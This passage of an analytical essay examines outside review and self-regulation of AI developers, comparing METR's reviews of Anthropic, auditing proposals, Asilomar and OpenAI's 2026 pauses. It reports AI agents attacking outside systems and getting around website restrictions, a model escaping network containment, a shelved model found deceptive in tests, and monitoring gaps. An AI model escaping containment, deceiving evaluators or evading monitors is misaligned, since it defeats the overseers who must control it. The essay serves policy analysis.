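| Invited: METR's October review of Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | A review that Anthropic could redact or veto | None |
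| Contracted: Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, which also pays | Access comparable to an employee's | No settled standard | None announced |
| Embedded: METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's | Its own reports, with narrow redactions | None announced |
| Embedded: OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Their own reports, with redactions and possible delays | None announced |
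| Legally required: European Commission | The Commission | The model, including its source code if necessary | Findings that protect trade secrets | Yes, within the EU market |

The categories overlap, since Accenture's staff will be both paid and embedded. Anthropic has compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The two have similar access, but the METR team lacks an examiner's authority. A bank examiner represents a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot end the arrangement.

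Payment is another weakness. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is large and has many other clients, so losing Anthropic's money might not hurt it much. But it also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. In the auditor experiment described earlier, merely reading that a company had hired them made auditors more likely to approve its accounts. A reviewer who doesn't intend to mislead anyone could therefore still become too lenient.

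The timing of the new arrangements fits the view that incentives and institutions matter most in whether companies accept review. Anthropic relies much more openly than OpenAI on a comparison belief, yet both accepted outside review within about a month of each other, after their agents had attacked or interfered with other people's systems. Companies including Anthropic had also signed a White House accord promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The companies' beliefs about themselves probably changed little that summer, while the pressure on them grew considerably. However, the incidents may also have persuaded sincere people that they needed help.

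### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three threats: misaligned models, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report uses eight claims to argue that misalignment was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. One is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Others are that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent several other kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

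Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall level of risk as of July 2026, but they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training.

This disagreement about reasons matters because capabilities are the part most likely to change. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe requires that a model be able to cause one without being noticed, that the model be severely misaligned, and that safeguards fail. Suppose also that the probability of each condition is estimated with the others taken into account, so that multiplying the three gives the total risk.

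| | Company's estimate | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The model is capable enough | 2% | 2% |
| It is severely misaligned | 5% | 20% |
| The safeguards fail | 20% | 50% |
| Total risk now | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Total risk once a model is certainly capable enough | 1% | 10% |

The reviewer and the company might both call the risk low today. With a more capable model, the reviewer's estimate would be 1 in 10 and the company's 1 in 100, and they would probably disagree about whether to release it.

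Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The second criticism is serious because a method that would indicate low risk whether or not a model was dangerous provides very little evidence that the model is safe.

They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since describing what monitors miss could help someone evade monitoring. But a careful reader who saw only the published report would have thought too well of the monitoring.

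The researchers describe their review as relatively lightweight. After Anthropic commented on a draft, they made minor changes but kept all their conclusions. A company's right of veto is a problem even when the company doesn't use it in a particular case, because readers see only the reviews it has allowed and cannot tell how many harsher ones it might have blocked.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. After seeing additional private material, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

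METR returned to the subject in November with much better access, including a private version of the August report and a lot of unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But the review also finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, so better access did not simply reassure METR.

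Anthropic kept working with a reviewer that had criticised it in public, and gave it more access. This is good evidence for the favourable view of developers, which predicts that people who want to prevent harm will let others publish bad news. It is weaker evidence that review affected the company's decisions. METR's two reviews of the August report came out about 14 and 16 weeks after the middle of July, and a developer can train or release another model in that time. The criticism was also easier for Anthropic to accept because METR agreed both times with the August report about the overall risk. A review that concluded the risk was too high would be a harder test of the company's willingness to accept criticism.

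### The case for audits and the case for secrecy

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies should not be "checking their own homework". They say publishing more information would help but would not be enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret and most readers could not interpret them anyway. They propose that independent experts examine the secret material and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do. The experts would look at the whole company, including models that only its staff use, how it protects its systems from theft, and how it makes safety decisions.

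They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest, which they considered the best current practice in January 2026, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, which gives auditors more access to private information and relies less on the company's statements. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to change the result. Nobody yet knows how to reach the top two levels. An audit's conclusions should also expire when the facts behind them change. This would have been useful for METR's October judgment, which depended on the limits of particular models.

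Brundage and colleagues propose keeping auditors independent by having them disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work on standard terms so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Another body would check the auditors. Several of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or insure against its risks and would gain work if companies took this advice. Their argument doesn't depend on their motives, but their reasons for distrusting companies' assessments of themselves also apply to auditors who recommend more auditing.

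Anthropic gives two main reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help people with bad intentions, and some is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power the company uses and how it trains its models. The security reason is strong when the information is about how a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Trade secrets are a weaker reason to keep a reviewer out, because the reviewer can promise confidentiality. In both cases the company usually decides what counts as sensitive, and it may sincerely find more reasons to withhold embarrassing material than flattering material.

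METR's terms for the November review partly deal with this. Anthropic could redact any private information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether a conclusion depended on it. Readers would then know if something important was missing, though not what it was.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra worries that people are discussing how to "verify" and "audit" safety before the science is ready. Financial auditors can check accounts against accounting standards, but nobody has an equivalent standard for whether a model might escape human control. A model that does well on safety tests may only have learned to pass them. Cotra therefore wants companies to share evidence about risk more openly, so that researchers can develop standards instead of relying on private judgments.

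Brundage and colleagues would answer that confidential details need expert reviewers however mature the science is. Companies could partly satisfy both positions by publishing most of their evidence and reserving confidential review for the rest. In METR's October review, well-informed experts who read Anthropic's internal report could offer only a best guess, which supports Cotra's worry. But they also found a weakness in the monitoring that the public evidence had not revealed, so the review also supports Brundage and colleagues' case for confidential review.

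### Reviewers who can say no

Developers give up the most control when a reviewer can stop them. In June 2026, Amodei called for reviewers to have this power when he proposed testing modelled on aviation. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence under the bill, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

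In aviation, a manufacturer has to show that a new aircraft is safe before anyone may sell tickets for it. Under the bill, by contrast, a model would be presumed acceptable until officials proved otherwise, and the company would largely control the evidence they needed. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

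Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill stronger in some ways than the main proposal already before Congress and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, included the bill in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. He also listed things the company had done for safety to its own disadvantage, including supporting California's SB 53 and delaying the release of Claude Mythos.

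A good record is a reason to trust Anthropic, but it does not answer the objection to the bill, because the law would cover every frontier company. If Anthropic believes its rivals are less careful, it should want the government to be able to stop them without first proving that a catastrophe is imminent. That belief therefore cannot explain this part of the bill. Anthropic may have wanted a version that Congress would pass. It may also have feared that officials would abuse a stronger power, since it had clashed with the Pentagon. Or it may have been reluctant to let anyone overrule its own judgment. The text of the bill does not show which explanation is right.

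The European Union already has an outside reviewer for general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

The Commission's powers may not cover the work that caused the trouble in the summer of 2026. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, but some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could stop a product from being sold in Europe but could not stop a company from testing an unreleased model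 internally. METR's staff can examine internal testing at Anthropic but have no announced power to stop it. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

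## What rules well-meaning researchers write for themselves

In both biology and AI, researchers have written many of the rules for their own work. Biologists set the precedent in 1975, when they agreed on conditions for a new kind of genetic experiment before any government had regulated it.

### The Asilomar meeting

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, an American biochemist, had added bacterial genes to a virus that causes tumours in rodents, and planned to put the result into bacteria. He paused because the bacteria might escape and give people cancer, as Gillum, Poste and colleagues (2023) recount in *Biotech promises miracles. But the risks call for more oversight*. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to put off the experiments that worried the group most, such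 as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Researchers largely complied.

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most were molecular biologists, and many wanted to do the experiments under discussion. The organisers also invited a few lawyers and some journalists, but hardly anyone who could speak for laboratory technicians or people who lived near the laboratories.

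David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA by excluding biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes from discussion. This let the participants spend their few days on accidents, the hazard they were best qualified to discuss. But they had also agreed not to discuss deliberate misuse at about the time the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons, though few of them could have known about it.

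The participants decided that most experiments could resume if the safeguards matched the estimated danger. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the lab, and scientists would put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines for the laboratories it funded. The NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated.

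Admirers see Asilomar as a success for responsible science. Researchers noticed a possible danger in their own work before it harmed anyone, and gave up experiments that could have made their careers. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA since. But the experiments may never have been very dangerous, in which case the good outcome doesn't show that the rules would have contained a real threat.

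Critics see the meeting as a way for scientists to keep control. According to Gillum and colleagues, the organisers wanted to calm public fears and show that scientists could police themselves, and the light oversight that followed has largely endured. Senator Edward Kennedy objected at the time that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some of this research at local universities. A panel of residents studied the research for months and then let it go ahead under slightly stricter conditions, so outsiders were able to judge it without shutting it down.

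Both verdicts may be right, because the same people could be sincerely worried and also want to stay in charge. Lawyers at the meeting gave them another motive by warning that they could be sued if someone fell ill.

### American rules on dual-use research since 2012

The American government has since added several sets of rules on dangerous research. Who reviews a project has changed, but most of the rules still depend on the researcher to report the danger.

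| Policy | Who first flags a project | Who then reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy for funding agencies | The agencies, by checking the research they fund | The same agencies |
| 2014 policy for institutions | The lead researcher | A committee at the researcher's institution |
| 2017 framework for research that could create pandemic viruses | The agency considering the grant | A panel in the federal health department |
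| 2024 policy combining the earlier ones | The lead researcher, before and during the project | The institution, then the funding agency, with a further review for the riskiest work |
| May 2025 executive order | Institutions and researchers, under threat of penalties | The funding agencies |

The 2012 and 2014 policies covered 15 microbes and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. Researchers therefore had to answer fairly specific questions, such as whether the work would make a microbe more harmful, rather than just decide whether it was worrying. This design is sensible because a general question would have missed the scientists in the 2007 survey who placed their work in an official class of concern but did not call it dual-use.

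Even a good committee can't review a project it never hears about. Suppose researchers flag 70 per cent of the projects that need attention, and the committee handles 90 per cent of those correctly. Then 63 per cent of the projects that need attention are handled correctly. A perfect committee would raise that figure only to 70 per cent, but if researchers flagged 90 per cent of the projects, the original committee would handle 81 per cent correctly.

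The 2024 policy covered many more microbes and toxins and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly research that makes a microbe more harmful or more transmissible in ways that could seriously endanger the public. He also directed the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

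Under the order, institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years. But the NIH began by asking grant holders to identify which of their own projects met the definition. A heavy penalty only encourages researchers to report their work if they expect someone to discover what they leave out. Otherwise it may discourage reporting, since a researcher who flags a project can lose it at once.

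These policies also covered only part of the research. Gillum and colleagues noted in 2023 that the policies applied to federally funded work, most of it at universities, and not to private companies. The 2025 order called for a plan to deal with privately funded research as well.

### Four questions about AI safety frameworks

An AI company's safety framework resembles the biologists' rules, except that the company usually does the reviewing as well as the flagging. To see how much a framework depends on the company, one can ask who decides whether a model has reached a danger threshold, who judges the safeguards, who can change the rule, and who can enforce it.

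The table gives the answers for three leading companies. It draws on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and, for Google DeepMind, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks experts to grade companies for the index twice a year. The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose some of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it.

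| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a model has reached a threshold? | The chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", an employee | The company, with advice from an internal safety group | The company |
| Who judges the safeguards? | The same two people; the board and the Trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | Company leaders, who can reject the safety group's advice | The company, without a formal independent audit |
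| Who can change the rule? | The board, after consulting the Trust | The company | The company |
| Who can enforce it? | The board and the officer | Company leaders, with oversight by a board committee | It is unclear who could stop a release against the executives' wishes |

Outsiders have some influence. Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a sufficiently capable model and leaves out important information, and it has promised to commission a yearly check on whether it followed its own procedures. But the reviewer can only criticise, and the yearly check doesn't assess whether the decisions were right.

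California's SB 53 goes further, because the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published framework. The company can still change that framework if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to comply with the law, so the state may not be able to enforce the more ambitious promises in their voluntary policies.

If the answer to all four questions is "the developer", the rule protects the public only while the developer stays careful and judges well. New managers or stronger competition can make a developer less careful, and even a careful one can make an honest mistake. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year of either happening, the rule would have a 77 per cent chance of lasting five years. If an outsider with the power to act would catch half of these failures, the chance would rise to 88 per cent.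 The outsider doesn't have to be wiser than the developer, as long as the two don't make the same mistakes at the same time.

Companies can reach conclusions that hurt them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its framework. Nobody outside the company had forced this decision, which meant stricter safeguards during development.

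Anthropic's record shows how a developer can loosen its own rules without acting in bad faith. In October 2024 the company disclosed several small breaches of its policy, including finishing a set of tests three days late, and judged that they all posed minimal risk. The new version of the policy extended the time allowed between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, and applied the standard for the first time the same month. Anthropic (2026) calls that revision minor in its online log of policy changes.

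Each of these changes may have been sensible, and outsiders know about them because Anthropic published them. But the company broke the rule, judged how much the breach mattered and then rewrote the rule, all without needing anyone else's agreement.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The policy Anthropic published in September 2023 tied each level of AI capability to a set of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the requirement that the company "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. This requirement did not depend on what other companies did, and in 2024 Anthropic described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

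Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, about which Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
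- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is containing the risk well, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

Anthropic's promise to delay covers the situations in which a delay would do least to help a reckless rival. It doesn't cover a close race against a less careful company, which is probably when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but that doesn't oblige it to pause.

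Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not good evidence that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities would prompt governments to act, but politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.
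- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible", and thought that companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic said that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

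A developer can most easily defend revising its rules when it has learned something new about the hazard. Anthropic had learned that thresholds are hard to measure, but this is also a reason for caution. A company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can assume that it has, and Anthropic did so when the necessary safeguards were practical. The argument that pausing alone would make the world more dangerous is less new, since Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. It also depends on the belief that the companies that carry on would be less careful than Anthropic.

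Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones go ahead, had "not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise before keeping it had required much sacrifice. This was more honest than waiting until it wanted to release a dangerous model, but nobody found out whether Anthropic would have kept it.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had replaced firm limits with a promise to make arguments it would itself find reasonable. He credited the company for admitting the change openly.

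The experts behind the Future of Life Institute's index were harsher. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute recommended that the company reverse it. The experts still gave Anthropic's framework a B−, the highest mark of the nine companies, while OpenAI's received a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C. Anthropic's overall grade of C+ was also the highest. The marks are the judgments of seven people working mostly from public information, and the institute has since publicly condemned Anthropic for racing to build self-improving AI.

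The index also has evidence on Amodei's "Race to the Top". Within months of Anthropic's first framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three early policies it compared set conditions for halting development. By mid-2026, according to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause even if competitors didn't. If other companies follow a careful company when it adopts a rule, they probably also follow when it abandons one. But these four may have been responding to the same competition rather than copying one another.

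The policy changed Anthropic's conduct while the promise was in force. The company says it developed better filters against chemical and biological weapons because its own rules required them. It also found that it could meet that requirement at a reasonable cost, so the best evidence that the policy worked comes from a case where obeying it was affordable.

Anthropic replaced the promise partly with public goals, and it grades its own progress toward them. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Setting public goals can evidently get work done, but Anthropic chose this goal, designed the comparison and decided that it had succeeded.

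If developers' belief in their own good intentions distorts their judgment, we would expect them to leave themselves more discretion than they allow others. Anthropic's new policy partly fits this, because its recommendations for the industry are stricter than the company's plans for itself. However, Anthropic also recommends that independent bodies judge every frontier developer's safety arguments, including its own. A company that simply trusted itself more than others would be unlikely to recommend that.

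### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

A company can change its own policies, so people who worry about its future conduct sometimes try to give outsiders some control over its decisions. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 for this purpose. The trustees can elect some of the company's directors, and under the original plan they would eventually be able to elect a majority. They own no shares, so they don't lose money when a product is delayed.

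The Trust has less power over the safety policy than over the board. The board must consult the Trust before changing the policy but does not need its consent, so the board could drop the promise to pause even if the trustees objected. The trustees' influence was indirect, through the directors they had chosen. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because its rivals pose risks anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. This checks the replacement argument, where a company's belief that it is more careful than its rivals matters most.

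In April 2026 Anthropic strengthened the Trust by giving the trustees the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewer. It also promised them regular briefings. Better information should help, because trustees who hear only from management may come to share its view.

Under the Trust's original design, a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, so many people who had no part in founding the company now own some of it. The Trust's strength after the listing depends on how large that majority must be and who holds the votes. Public shareholders can also pressure managers by selling their shares, even if they never vote to change the Trust.

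OpenAI's non-profit board also had strong legal powers in 2023, but it could not uphold its decision once the staff and the company's main partner opposed it. Anthropic's trustees might face the same difficulty if they used their directors to block a valuable product. Staff, customers and investors can all pressure a board into reversing a decision it had the legal power to make.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

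Companies sometimes show more restraint than their rules require, and OpenAI did so several times in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, after meeting new safety and security requirements, as it explains in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring safeguards used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output.

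They also failed within a month. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network controls and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

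OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and decided not to resume training the model involved. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said a central system could now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Frontier training now runs without live internet access.

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (Otago Daily Times, 2026) reported the decision. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

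The company also began to introduce safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. A developer can pass a checklist by completing each test, but in a safety case it must explain why the tests are good evidence of safety, which lets readers challenge the weakest step.

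In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants. In those industries, a regulator usually decides whether a safety case is good enough. If OpenAI both writes and accepts its own safety cases, its reasoning will be clearer, but the same people will still decide whether training can continue.

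Scientists made a similar point about the shelved model in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people were debating the question, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

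### Care or outside pressure

By then OpenAI was under plenty of pressure, which gave it good reasons to look careful even if its managers were not. In June it had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the Trump administration's request, and Altman reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The Hugging Face attack led to a Senate investigation. In September Australian authorities learned that in June an OpenAI agent had got around restrictions on a government health statistics website.

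The best way to tell whether the company acted out of care or under pressure is to ask what outsiders would have known if it had done nothing. The July attack had a victim outside OpenAI, so the company could hardly have kept it quiet, which makes the August pause weak evidence of care. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because the disappointing results came from the company's own tests and it could have interpreted them more generously. The September pause falls in between, because it followed an incident inside OpenAI, but the company announced it hours after disclosing other incidents.

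Pressure could still explain the shelved model. If OpenAI had released a deceptive model during a Senate investigation and the model had then caused harm, its managers would have had to explain why they ignored their own tests. Most likely, care and pressure both played a part. Staff who worried about safety found the problems, and the events of the summer made it easier for them to win the argument for shelving the model. Researchers could test this by checking OpenAI's unpublished results from quieter years to see whether it released models that had done equally badly.

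OpenAI's pauses also share a weakness with the one before Asilomar. The company decided when to stop, wrote the conditions for starting again and judged that it had met them. The first pause ended with new safeguards, including an automatic shutdown that failed a few weeks later. OpenAI probably believed it was ready, but an outsider might have asked for a demonstration of the shutdown first.

Anthropic took a different position in August, arguing that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic was applying a comparison belief to a real decision. Two months later, it disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. These actions did little harm, so they don't prove that Anthropic should have paused in August, but they show that its safeguards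 were less reliable than it had suggested.

By the end of November Anthropic was holding back too. On the day its shares were listed, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

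Anthropic paused the release of new models on its own nine months after declining to promise that it would act alone, and just after gaining public shareholders who might object. This is good evidence that a company can be more careful than its written rules require. But the 2023 promise covered training as well as release, and under this pause Anthropic can still build new models and use them internally. It can also end the pause whenever it likes.

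Both companies now want rules that would also bind their rivals. Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On the day Anthropic announced its pause, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that all developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass agreed levels of capability. OpenAI said its own pause hurt its competitive position, which gives it a reason to want rivals under the same rule. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not yet set the first threshold or explain how a company would pass the check.
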